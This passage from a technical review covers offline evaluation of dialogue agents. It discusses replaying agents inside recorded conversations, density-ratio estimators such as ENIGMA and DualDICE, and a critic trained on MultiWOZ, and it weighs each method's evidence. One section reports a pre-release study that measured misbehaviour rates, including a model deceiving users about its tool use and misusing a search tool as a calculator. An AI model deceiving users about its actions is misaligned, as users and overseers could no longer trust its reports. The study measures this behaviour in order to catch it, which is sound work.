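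$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{b}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,q(s,a)\,]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,q(s,a)\,]$$

Recordings give the average on the left, which is over the human agents' states, and live conversations give the one on the right. Suppose an agent replies well in 95% of ordinary states but in only half of the states that follow one of its own mistakes. If 1% of the recorded states follow a similar mistake, it scores 94.6% on the recordings. In live ten-turn conversations where the agent never recovers from a mistake, about 20% of its turns come after one, and it would score 86%.

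*Ditch the Gold Standard* gives evidence of this effect. People held 1,446 conversations with four programs that answer questions about a passage, and judged the answers. When the researchers supplied the correct conversation history, GraphFlow scored higher than the simpler BERT (64.9 against 63.2 on a measure of shared words). In the live conversations, people judged BERT correct more often (82.6% against 81.0%). BERT's advantage came from questions that the passage could not answer, since people also found GraphFlow better on the answerable ones. People asked more unanswerable questions when talking to a program than in the recorded human conversations, partly because the program's mistakes disrupted the conversation.

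When the researchers gave each program its own earlier answers instead, the scores put all four programs in the same order as people did, even though some of the recorded questions no longer fitted the conversation. The customer's messages still make sense with the correct history, but the agent's own history preserves the effect of its mistakes on its later replies, so neither is always better.

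The human agent's replies can also act as examples for the dialogue agent. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that a model may copy the style of these replies or learn the order of function calls from them, which would inflate its scores on later turns. They suspect this happened with Llama 3.1 405B, which seemed to do better in longer conversations, although only 25 of their test cases came from conversations with more than ten customer turns. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about video and sound, similarly found that supplying correct earlier answers sometimes raised later scores, and that the models soon copied the short format of those answers.

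Two other features of *CONFETTI* make it easier than live service. The same annotator wrote both the customer's and the agent's messages, so the two sides rarely misunderstand each other by accident. The test also looks up function results in the recording instead of running the functions, so a wrong call doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, estimated how much a model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. They took 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user had given task instructions gradually. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. The final scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

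The researchers picked 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements made no difference. Some of these gains would have occurred anyway, because a model that has failed once may succeed on a second attempt. The researchers checked this for one of the five models and found that the replacements brought larger gains than second attempts alone.

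The 0.027 figure covers only the harm a bad reply does by misleading the model later in the conversation. The user's messages stayed the same, whereas a real customer would also react to the bad reply.

### Replaying an agent's work after a change of model

Researchers working on software agents have studied the same problem more directly, because they can restore an earlier state exactly. A company may want to know what would happen if a cheaper model took over a programming task halfway through. A common shortcut is to look up each model's recorded results and assume that the rest of the recorded work would have gone the same way. Gonuguntla tested this assumption by comparing each of her model switches with a control run in which the original model continued.

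She recreated the state at each switch by re-running the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment, up to 30% or 70% of the way through the original run. She then gave the recorded messages to the model taking over. All but one of the 11,702 commands she re-ran gave the same success or error code as before, so she had recreated the states almost perfectly.

The table shows the proportion of later recorded steps that remained valid, meaning the new run had not yet departed from the recording.

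| Models and switching point | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to large, 30% through | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small model to large, 70% through | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large model to small, 30% through | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large model to small, 70% through | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, only 3–8% of the recorded steps were still valid. The small model also soon departed from its own earlier run, even at the setting that should make a model's output repeatable, so the recording was a poor guide to what the small model would do. When the small model took over from the large one, the switch caused about three quarters of the lost steps, and the rest would have been lost even if the large model had continued.

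These figures probably exaggerate how much the work changed, because any difference in a command's wording counts as a departure, even if the two commands do the same thing. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family, and each of the six pairs of runs covered only 30 tasks. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks when working alone, so there were few successes to compare. A method that looked up the other model's recorded result predicted the outcome correctly in at least 96.6% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that never happened.

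A dialogue agent may depart from its recordings more slowly than this. A customer who wants to fly on 12 August will keep asking for that date, so different conversations tend to return to the same facts. But researchers can't run the same experiment on recordings of real people, because they can't restart a customer from the middle of a conversation.

### When the method works well

Scoring replies inside recorded conversations is inexpensive, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Every agent faces the same states, so a developer can compare two versions of an agent reply by reply. The method evaluates an agent's first reply fairly because the agent has not yet influenced the customer's messages. On later turns, it fairly measures only how well the agent replies in a given state.

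The best evidence for the method comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After each release, the researchers compared their predictions with the rates in live traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

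Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction in 84% of cases. The method was less impressive compared with the simple assumption that a new model misbehaves as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

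The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web search tool as a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own live conversations and compared the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so using another model's conversations added relatively little error.

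This was a favourable case for the method because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are neighbouring versions of one product and lead users into similar states. An error of a factor of 2.5 is also tolerable when a developer is looking for rare misbehaviour. But for a booking agent that fails in 10% of conversations, an error of that size could put the predicted failure rate anywhere between 4% and 25%.

The predictions got worse when the recordings were less similar to the new model's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with public conversations between people and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were still within a factor of about three on average, but the correlation was 0.65. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to using tools and carrying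 out long tasks than for the others. The old conversations are mostly brief and contain little such work.

### From pharmacists' conversations to a live service

Some developers use recorded human conversations to choose an agent before deploying it to customers. In *Grounded in Reality*, a study from Alibaba, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to ask patients about their symptoms before recommending medicine. They used 2,000 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients, and kept 400 for evaluation.

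Learn-to-Ask uses a more lenient scoring method than BLEU. At each point in a conversation, another language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the facts the pharmacist went on to collect. The agent's question scores 1 if it asks directly about any of these facts, 0.5 if it is only relevant and 0 otherwise. If the pharmacist asked about fever and then about coughing, an agent that asks about coughing first still scores 1. A second measure records how often the agent correctly stops asking questions once the pharmacist had learned enough.

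Training raised the share of the smaller model's questions that got full marks from 13% to 41%, and the share of cases in which it stopped at the right time from 16% to 93%. As with LAVA, the training rewarded the same qualities the test measured, so these gains can't show how well the agent would do with patients. A question also gets no credit for bringing out a fact the pharmacist never asked about, even if that fact matters for the patient's safety.

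The team then released a larger model, trained on more than 100 times as much data, in an online service that recommends medicines and has thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, the model collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. Customers who talked to it were 1.87 times as likely to buy something as customers of a parallel service with human staff.

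Wei and colleagues at Alibaba regard this as strong evidence that their offline scores predict success with real users. The result shows that an agent chosen partly by such scores can work in practice. But the purchase figure compares the agent with past data from another service, whose customers may have been different, rather than with the live test's control group. A purchase also doesn't necessarily mean that the customer received good advice. Wei and colleagues describe the agent's performance as better than that of human experts in the abstract, but as comparable in the conclusion.

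To show that the offline scores predict live results, the team would have needed to release several models and check whether the better-scoring ones also did better with patients. The ranking of the two models changed between datasets. The smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one on the 400 recorded conversations, but the larger model was clearly better on the much bigger production data. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of training data in the first experiment, which may be right, since both models had more in the second.

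## Estimating an agent's score with density ratios: ENIGMA

Importance weighting needs the probability of every recorded reply, which is unknown for human agents. Scoring new replies inside old transcripts does not need this probability, but the customers in those transcripts were responding to a different agent. ENIGMA, which Jiang and colleagues developed in 2021, avoids both problems. It learns the density ratios directly from the recordings and uses them as weights to average the recorded scores. A developer needs only the recorded conversations, their final scores and a copy of the target agent that can write a reply in any recorded state.

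ENIGMA builds on DICE (distribution correction estimation), a family of reinforcement learning methods that estimate density ratios without a model of the behaviour policy. Existing DICE methods could not handle conversations, which end after different numbers of turns, so Jiang and colleagues adapted them.

### Making every conversation equally long

DICE methods assume a process that never ends, because they work with the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state. Jiang and colleagues turn conversations into such a process. They set a maximum length, T<sub>max</sub>, and pad each shorter conversation with artificial turns in which the agent can only move on to the next turn. After the last artificial turn, a new customer opens a new conversation, so the result is an endless chain of conversations of equal length.

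They prove that the chain has exactly one long-run distribution of states and replies. Each position in a conversation has probability 1/T<sub>max</sub> under this distribution, and each conversation has only one score. The policy value V(π) is therefore T<sub>max</sub> times the average score per turn.

Without the artificial turns, the average would also depend on how long the conversations are. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two possible conversations, one that scores 0 and one that scores 1. The target agent has the failed conversation 20% of the time and the successful one 80% of the time, so its policy value is 0.8. If the failed conversation has t<sub>1</sub> turns and the successful one t<sub>2</sub>, the average score per turn is

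$$\frac{0.2\times 0+0.8\times 1}{0.2\,t_1+0.8\,t_2}$$

The table works this out for lengths of five and ten turns.

| | Failure takes 10 turns, success 5 | Failure takes 5 turns, success 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score per turn without padding | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Score per turn with padding to 10 turns | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Policy value | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A developer would have to multiply 0.133 by six, the average length of the target agent's conversations, to get back to 0.8. But the developer has no live conversations from which to measure that average. With padding, the multiplier is always ten.

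### Learning the ratio

Let ζ(s, a) be the density ratio of state s and reply a. Each recorded turn supplies s, a and the next state s′, which also contains the customer's answer to a. The developer then has the target agent write its own reply a′ in state s′. ENIGMA finds the ratios by solving

$$\max_{\zeta\ge 0}\;\min_{\nu,\lambda}\;\;\mathbb{E}_D\big[\zeta(s,a)\,\big(\nu(s',a')-\nu(s,a)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\zeta(s,a)-1\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[f(\zeta(s,a))\big]$$

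where E<sub>D</sub> is an average over the recorded turns, and ν is a second function that the program learns alongside ζ.

The part with ν enforces a balance condition on the ratios. In an endless chain, an agent arrives at each state-reply pair as often as it leaves it. So if the ratios turn the recorded frequencies into the target agent's frequencies, the weighted average of any function ν is the same over the present pairs and the next pairs. If the ratios are wrong, the two averages differ for some ν, and the minimisation can then make the whole expression arbitrarily low. The maximisation over ζ therefore has to find ratios that make the two averages equal for every ν.

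The example of the skipped confirmation shows how this works. The recorded agents skip the confirmation in 1% of conversations and the target agent in 40%. Let ν be some number c when the agent skips the confirmation and 0 everywhere else, and assume that the two policies are identical up to that point. The part with ν is then proportional to

$$c\,(0.40-0.01\,\zeta_{\text{skip}})$$

If the ratio for skipping is below 40, a large negative c makes this expression very low, and if it is above 40, a large positive c does the same. Only a ratio of exactly 40 prevents this. The same reasoning gives a ratio of 0.61 for the conversations with a confirmation. Importance weighting gives the same weights, but ENIGMA gets them without anyone calculating the 1%, because skipped confirmations already make up 1% of the recorded turns at that point.

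Ratios that are all zero also balance, so the part with λ requires the ratios to average 1.

The last part, with α, penalises large ratios. Jiang and colleagues use f(ζ) = ζ² and α = 1. If the recordings cover everything the target agent does, the other two conditions already determine the ratios, so the penalty makes training steadier without changing the exact solution.

The scores do not appear in this objective. Jiang and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over methods that learn to predict the score, which must work out how much each earlier turn contributed to a conversation's single score. The detailed algorithm in their appendix does add a term, with adjustable strength, that favours larger ratios for conversations with higher scores.

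The objective also avoids context mismatch, because the customer's message in s′ always follows the reply it actually answered. The reply a′ is only what the target agent would say next, and the program never pairs it with a customer's answer. However, the ratios apply to only one target agent, so a developer has to repeat the training for each new agent.

### From ratios to a score

The program solves the problem approximately, by alternating small updates to ζ with small updates to ν and λ, so the ratios do not average exactly 1. Jiang and colleagues correct this at the end by dividing by the sum of the ratios, which they call post-normalisation. The estimate is

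$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i \zeta_i R_i}{\sum_i \zeta_i}$$

where R<sub>i</sub> is the score of recorded conversation i, and ζ<sub>i</sub> is the ratio for its last state and reply.

For a whole conversation, the exact density ratio equals the importance weight. ENIGMA is therefore a self-normalised importance-weighting estimator with learned weights, and it needs the same coverage as other importance-weighting methods.

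Dividing by the sum of the final ratios would also cancel the effect of conversation length if the ratios were exact. The paper's general formula sums over every turn, so it needs padding.

### What the pretrained encoder adds

A program that treated every text as unrelated to the others would have no data on most of the pairs (s′, a′). The minimisation could then set ν to any value on those pairs, and no ratios would balance. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by building ζ and ν on RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a very large amount of text.

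RoBERTa turns the conversation into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. One small network converts these numbers into ζ, squaring its output so that the ratio is never negative, and another converts them into ν. Both networks use the same copy of RoBERTa, whose weights are also updated during training. The program processes a whole conversation at once and uses a mask to hide later messages from each reply. At each point, the recorded reply and the target agent's reply follow the same history.

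If the target agent asks "What day do you want to leave?" where the recorded agent asked "What day would you like to travel?", RoBERTa represents the two questions by similar numbers. ν therefore has similar values for both, and moderate ratios are enough for balance. Jiang and colleagues plotted these representations in two dimensions. The replies of the recorded agents and the target agent largely overlapped with the pretrained model but were scattered with a randomly initialised one. The plot shows that RoBERTa represents the agents' replies similarly, but not whether the representations capture the differences that determine a booking's success.

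The encoder can also hide missing coverage. If no recorded agent ever skipped the confirmation, the balance condition in the example would become 0.40 = 0, which has no solution, and that would at least warn the developer. A network that represents skipping and confirming as similar replies can still fit a compromise and return a number. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, surveys methods for estimating such ratios in many sciences and describes this fault in methods that learn a ratio by regression. The training objective remains well defined outside the recorded data, but the ratios there are extrapolated rather than estimated.

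### The flight-booking experiment

Jiang and colleagues trained 24 flight-booking agents on AirDialogue. All had the same design and learned by imitating the human agents, but they differed in the number of training conversations, from 5,000 to the whole corpus, and in how strongly the training emphasised choosing the right flight and the right status.

Twenty doctoral students in mathematics, statistics, computer science and operations research played the customers. The software showed each of them a customer's requirements and a menu of ready-made messages, such as "Start on 06/14 and return on 06/16." They could also type their own messages. After each conversation, the program scored the booking by the flight, the status and the weighted total. Each agent's average over its 100 conversations served as its true score.

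To evaluate an agent, ENIGMA used only the 2,300 conversations of the other 23 agents. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the true scores, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They compared ENIGMA with BLEU, perplexity and self-play, in which the agent talks with a program trained to act as the customer. For a fair comparison, they trained that program on both AirDialogue and the new conversations.

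The table gives the average correlation over the three scores. The better agents are those with a flight score above 0.5, a status score above 0.7 and a total above 0.65.

| Method | All 24 agents | Better agents only |
|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Self-play | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Perplexity | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Both ENIGMA and self-play could easily identify the very bad agents. The difference between the two methods was much larger among the better agents, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between. On the flight score for these agents, self-play had a correlation of only 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ENIGMA.

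ENIGMA's advantage over self-play is too large to be due to chance. With 24 agents, its correlation of 0.97 for the total score has a 95% range of about 0.92 to 0.99, while self-play's 0.75 has a range of about 0.49 to 0.89. The results for BLEU and perplexity are less precise. An observed correlation of 0 among 24 agents is compatible with a true one as high as 0.4, so word overlap might be weakly related to success. But the results rule out a strong relationship among agents of this type, and they are much better evidence than the four MultiWOZ systems of Lubis and colleagues could provide.

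Jiang and colleagues also tested six rule-based agents that talked with a rule-based customer program. The best agent interpreted the customer perfectly, and the others' interpretations had varying amounts of noise added. ENIGMA's correlation for the total score was 0.99, compared with 0.10 for BLEU. This is an easy test, because the customer program reacts in a few predictable ways.

### Removing one component at a time

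To find out which parts of ENIGMA matter, Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time:

- When they replaced DICE with a method that learns to predict the score, the estimates stayed at 0 and the training never settled.
- Without post-normalisation, the estimates did not approach the true scores.
- Without the pretrained encoder, the estimates still approached the true scores but were less stable and less accurate.

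These tests covered only two of the 24 agents, which is enough to show large failures such as estimates stuck at 0, but too few to measure how much the encoder improves accuracy. The encoder mattered least, which is somewhat surprising because it is the component meant to compensate for missing coverage. The 24 agents may have been so similar that there was little to compensate for.

### Chit-chat agents and thinner data

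A second experiment used agents that chat without a task. In an earlier study, people had talked with 29 of them and rated each conversation on ten qualities, such as fluency, interest and whether the agent avoided repeating itself. The agents were trained on ConvAI2, a collection of 8,939 conversations between people playing assigned characters. Jiang and colleagues give the number of rated conversations as 3,316 in one place and 2,616 in another.

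They again evaluated each agent using the other agents' conversations. They also tried ENIGMA with only half or a tenth of the recordings. Finally, they removed all recorded conversations that the target agent would have repeated almost exactly, meaning that each of its replies could be turned into the recorded one with at most 15 small edits.

The table gives the averages over the ten qualities. Rank correlation measures only whether a method puts the agents in the right order.

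| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA, all recordings | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ENIGMA, half of the recordings | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| ENIGMA, a tenth of the recordings | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| ENIGMA, without near-copies | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Self-play, all recordings | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Self-play, without near-copies | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| BERTscore | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.30 |

ENIGMA beats self-play even with a tenth of the data, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise. But its advantage over BERTscore in ranking the agents disappears with a tenth of the data or without the near-copies. BERTscore uses a language model to compare the meaning of an agent's reply with that of a human reply. It needs only human-human conversations, whereas ENIGMA needs people to talk with similar agents first.

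The near-copies also make the test easier. If the target agent would have said almost the same things as the recorded agent throughout a conversation, the recording is almost a live test of the target agent. Jiang and colleagues removed these conversations to make the test more realistic, and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65. They don't report how many they removed, so some of the fall may come from having fewer recordings.

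They could not repeat this test on AirDialogue. Most of the booking agents had learned to use the same standard sentences, so removing the near-copies would have deleted, for example, most of the cancellations. They write that ENIGMA cannot make a reasonable estimate from such incomplete data, but give no figures.

The estimates for the chit-chat agents were also less accurate for unusually good or bad agents, especially without the near-copies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the recordings contained too few conversations with extreme scores. If so, the estimate for a new agent much better than all its predecessors would probably be too low.

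### How far the results generalise

These results show that ENIGMA can rank agents from the same family using each other's conversations. The 24 booking agents had the same design, training corpus and standard sentences. This is similar to the situation of a developer who has just changed an agent's training, but not to that of one who is replacing the agent with a different language model.

The ready-made messages also made the problem easier. In the example that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, they cover the customer's name, airports, dates and limits, and answers such as "Yes", "Ok" and "That's fine, thank you". None corrects a mistake or turns down an offer. The students could type a complaint, but clicking was faster, so most of the recorded customers probably reacted in much the same way whatever the agent said. Real customers would vary more, and each additional kind of reaction creates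 states that the recordings have to cover.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. If three agents have true scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a method estimates 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, the correlation is perfect, but the best agent's estimate is 0.18 too low. That error would matter to a developer deciding whether an agent is good enough to release, but not to one choosing the best agent. Jiang and colleagues give only correlations in their tables, but they also plot the estimates for four booking agents, including the best and the worst, and these settle close to the true scores.

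The true scores are uncertain by up to ten percentage points, so a correlation of 0.97 was possible only because the agents differed widely. The experiment therefore can't show whether ENIGMA would detect a two-point improvement, the size that developers of current agents often look for.

It is also unclear how the method accounts for the booking. Jiang and colleagues define the agent's actions as the sentences it writes, but the score depends on the name, flight and status the agent files. Unless the last action includes these, two agents that wrote the same messages but filed different flights would get the same ratios and estimate. This would do little harm when comparing agents of one family if the agents that write better messages also file more accurate bookings.

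### The untested case of the human-human corpus

ENIGMA seems well suited to recordings of people talking with each other, because it doesn't need the probabilities of the recorded replies. But Jiang and colleagues never used AirDialogue's 402,038 human conversations as the recorded data for ENIGMA. They used them to train the agents, to calculate BLEU and perplexity, and to train the customer program for self-play. ENIGMA's data came from people talking with automated agents in both experiments with people, and from two programs in the rule-based test.

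They relied instead on the argument that programs often reach states that are too rare in human conversations. They accepted that human recordings might be enough for scoring single replies, because a program trained on those recordings writes similar sentences.

The argument is plausible, but they could have tested it without recruiting anyone else. They had the corpus, its scores, and the 24 agents with their live results. Running ENIGMA on the corpus and comparing its estimates with the live results would have shown how much accuracy a developer loses by using human recordings.

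The number of failures in the corpus would probably not have been the obstacle. Human agents scored 1 in 88.5% of conversations and averaged 0.93 overall, so their other conversations averaged about 0.39. To estimate a value of 0.65, ENIGMA would need to weight these imperfect conversations by about 5 and the perfect ones by about 0.5. Such weights would reduce the 402,038 conversations to an effective sample of about 130,000, still far more than the 2,300 that Jiang and colleagues used.

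That calculation assumes that a program fails in the same ways people do, which is unlikely. ENIGMA gives a large weight to a recorded conversation only if the target agent would often have it, rather than choosing weights to match a score. Most of AirDialogue's wrong bookings read like normal ones, so the corpus would contain few conversations, successful or not, like those of a program that asks for the same date three times. The estimate would then depend mostly on the ordinary conversations and would probably be too high.

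### DualDICE at Google

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), another group at Google used a density-ratio method to evaluate a bot that talked about animals in the Google Assistant. At each turn, a component called the dialogue manager chose what to say from a list of candidates. The team wanted to compare several new dialogue managers with the existing one.

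A dozen paid raters had about 20,000 conversations with the bot and rated its messages from −3 to 7. The team applied DualDICE, an earlier DICE method, to these recordings. They chose a version that does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities, even though that policy was their own program. The policy varied its choices so rarely that dividing by its probabilities would have made the estimates very unstable. Raters then had 200 new conversations with each dialogue manager, without knowing which one they were talking to, and rated each conversation as a whole.

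For the nine dialogue managers with both an estimate and a new rating, the correlation between the two is 0.57. With so few managers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The estimates ranked the four managers built on one type of neural network correctly, but ranked the five built on another type much less accurately. All nine estimates were lower than the ratings, by an average of 0.7 points. Part of this gap may arise because the recordings contain ratings of single messages, while each new conversation had one overall rating.

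The team then tested several dialogue managers on users of the Google Assistant in an A/B test in December 2021 and January 2022. The results differed from the raters' judgements. The manager that raters liked least had 30% longer conversations than the existing one and 32% more explicit thanks or praise. The one they liked best, for which DualDICE could not produce an estimate, had conversations of about the same length as the existing manager and 27% more explicit complaints. Engagement and quality are different goals, but the paper also notes that raters behave differently from users. For example, they may carry on a conversation after it has become awkward. A density ratio corrects for differences between agents, but not for differences between the people in the recordings and the people the agent will serve.

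### Density ratios for language models since 2025

Recent work on language models uses density ratios mostly in training. A common technique limits how far the model under training can move from an earlier version by comparing the probabilities that the two give to the same text. The developer can run both models, and so can calculate these probabilities exactly. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) gives each turn of an agent's work its own weight in such a comparison. The comparison covers only the text the agent writes, not randomness in how the environment responds. This leaves out the main difficulty in evaluating a dialogue agent, where the environment's response is what the customer says next.

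The results for evaluation have been discouraging. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested importance weighting on replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They used one system's replies to predict which of several others was better. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the data to above 80%, but the estimates picked the better of two systems in only 47% of comparisons, no better than chance. Generating new replies with each system, and scoring them with a language model calibrated against a more expensive evaluator, identified the better system in 94%.

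The probabilities themselves were also unreliable. One of the systems was a copy of the one that had produced the recordings, so its weights should all have been equal and its effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%. ENIGMA doesn't use these probabilities and would not have this problem. Similar weights can be misleading with ENIGMA too, though, because the penalty on large ratios and the smoothing by the encoder both make the weights more even, whether or not the recordings cover the target agent.

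Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check. They measure how improbable each recorded reply is under the target model, per token (a word or part of a word), and count the reply as typical if its improbability is at or below the 90th percentile for the target model's own replies. For the systems that differed meaningfully from the recorded one, only 19–49% of the recorded replies were typical. They advise against relying on recorded data if the share is below 70%, and only near-copies of the recorded system met that threshold.

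A developer with a human-human corpus could run this check before trying ENIGMA, because the check requires only the target agent's probabilities, not the human agents'. But the check can't detect states that the agent would create through its own mistakes.

*OTROPE* (2026) combines scored replies from an old model with a larger number of unscored replies from the new one. Instead of a ratio of probabilities, it uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. It therefore doesn't need the probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal. Chen and colleagues point out that transport methods in general work even when two distributions don't overlap, but that they no longer estimate the original quantity. *OTROPE* also assumes that the old and new models receive the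 same kinds of prompts, which in a conversation is true only of the first message.

Researchers are also improving DICE methods outside dialogue. *Average-DICE* (2025) replaces the minimax problem with a regression and gave stable, accurate estimates in tests on control tasks. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with the same kind of ratio in a general setting, but assumes that the recordings cover everything the target policy does. Neither makes human-human recordings more usable, because those recordings lack that coverage.

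Liu and colleagues evaluated language-model agents that work over many turns by training a program to simulate the environment instead of using density ratios. They compared their method with five older ones, but none was a DICE method, so their experiments do not show how ENIGMA would perform on current agents. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem what a developer can still learn about the ratio for a single turn without a model of how the user behaves.

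## Training a critic on human-human conversations

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Lubis and colleagues evaluated automated agents directly from conversations between people. They trained a critic, a model that predicts a conversation's final score, on MultiWOZ, then used the critic to score the four booking systems from their user trial.

### The Bellman equation

Let Q(s, a) be the average final score that the target agent would earn if it gave reply a in state s and then continued the conversation in its own way. Each of these values depends on the values one turn later:

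$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation. The score at turn t is r<sub>t</sub>, which for a booking is 0 until the last turn. The next state s<sub>t+1</sub> includes the customer's answer to a<sub>t</sub>, and a<sub>t+1</sub> is the target agent's reply to that answer. The average is over the answers the customer might give and the replies the agent might then write. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later successes count for less. The last turn has no next state, so Q is the final score.

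The value of a reply is the reward the agent can expect from the situation the reply leads to. If γ is 1, the policy value is the average of Q over the customers' opening messages and the agent's first replies.

The example of the skipped confirmation shows how a critic uses the equation. Bookings succeed 98% of the time after a confirmation and 30% without one, and the target agent confirms 60% of the time. If the recordings contain both kinds of conversation, the critic can learn the values 0.98 and 0.30. The reply just before this point is then worth

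$$0.6\times 0.98+0.4\times 0.30=0.708$$

which is the agent's true success rate. The developer gets the 60% and 40% by running the agent on recorded states, so nobody has to know how often human agents confirm.

If no human agent ever skips the confirmation, the recordings contain no evidence about the value of skipping it, and the critic's network extrapolates that value from similar replies. The agent's estimated value would be 0.948 if the network predicted 0.90 for skipping, but 0.588 if it predicted 0. The Bellman equation then propagates the error to the value estimates for every earlier turn.

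### How Lubis and colleagues trained their critic

The training data were the 8,438 conversations in MultiWOZ's training set, each with a final score of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For each system they trained a separate critic, repeating these steps on 100,000 sampled conversations:

1. Take a clerk's reply from the recording and the tourist's answer to it.
2. Have the system under evaluation write its own reply to that answer.
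3. Use the critic to predict the value of the system's reply.
4. Move the critic's value for the clerk's reply closer to that prediction. On the last turn, move it closer to the recorded score.

In symbols, the training reduces

$$\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,Q'(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\,\big]\Big)^2$$

a<sub>t</sub> is the clerk's reply, π(s<sub>t+1</sub>) is the system's reply to the tourist's answer, and Q′ is a copy of the critic, updated slowly to keep training stable. Researchers call this bootstrapping because one prediction serves as the target for another. The estimate for the system is the average value the trained critic assigns to its replies to the opening messages of the 1,000 test conversations.

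The critic also receives the tourist's goal. A live agent doesn't have this information, but the critic can use it because it only evaluates conversations.

To make the critic cautious, Lubis and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. They ran each prediction several times with different parts switched off and kept the lowest result. If the predictions for a reply vary widely, which suggests that the critic had little relevant training data, the reply gets a lower value.

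This procedure removes context mismatch because each tourist message follows the clerk's reply that it answered, and no recorded message follows the system's reply.

### What the recordings still leave out

Every state in the training data comes from a conversation between two people, so none follows an error by the system. Suppose the system offers a hotel on the wrong night. The critic assigns a value to that offer, but the next training state contains the clerk's correct offer and a satisfied tourist. The equation defines Q as the result of letting the system run the whole conversation, but in the data the system speaks only once, in a conversation that a person has handled well up to that point.

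The critic also has to extrapolate to replies that no clerk gave. Lubis and colleagues suggest that a developer whose corpus shows desirable behaviour could give every conversation the maximum score. If γ is 1, a critic that always outputs 1 then satisfies the Bellman equation for any agent, including one that answers every message with nonsense. Their own experiment avoided this extreme case by using the recorded successes and failures, but those were failures by clerks and tourists, which show little about how a program fails.

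Placeholders can also keep the critic from detecting some errors. In the example conversation that Lubis and colleagues print, the replies contain placeholders for details such as the day of arrival, so a reply that books the wrong day reads exactly like one that books the right day.

### The critic's values and the user trial

The table compares the critic's values with the share of paid users who said the system had met their goal.

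| Policy | Critic value | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | 52.68 | – |
| AuGPT | 52.45 | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76 | 63.00% |
| HDSA | 49.00 | 55.25% |
| LAVA | 48.95 | 63.25% |

The four systems' scores span 3.5 points on the critic's scale and 35.5 points in human evaluation. Multiplying the critic's differences by ten would not make them match the human results. AuGPT and LAVA+PLAS differ by 0.69 points on the critic's scale and by 27.75 points in human evaluation. LAVA+PLAS and LAVA differ by 2.81 points on the critic's scale, but people found them equally successful.

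Lubis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.755 between the critic's values and human-judged success, and call it strong. With only four systems, two unrelated scores would have a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. Without AuGPT, the critic's correlation is 0.46, about the same as the 0.48 for the corpus success rate. The critic's advantage over that measure comes entirely from ranking AuGPT first instead of last.

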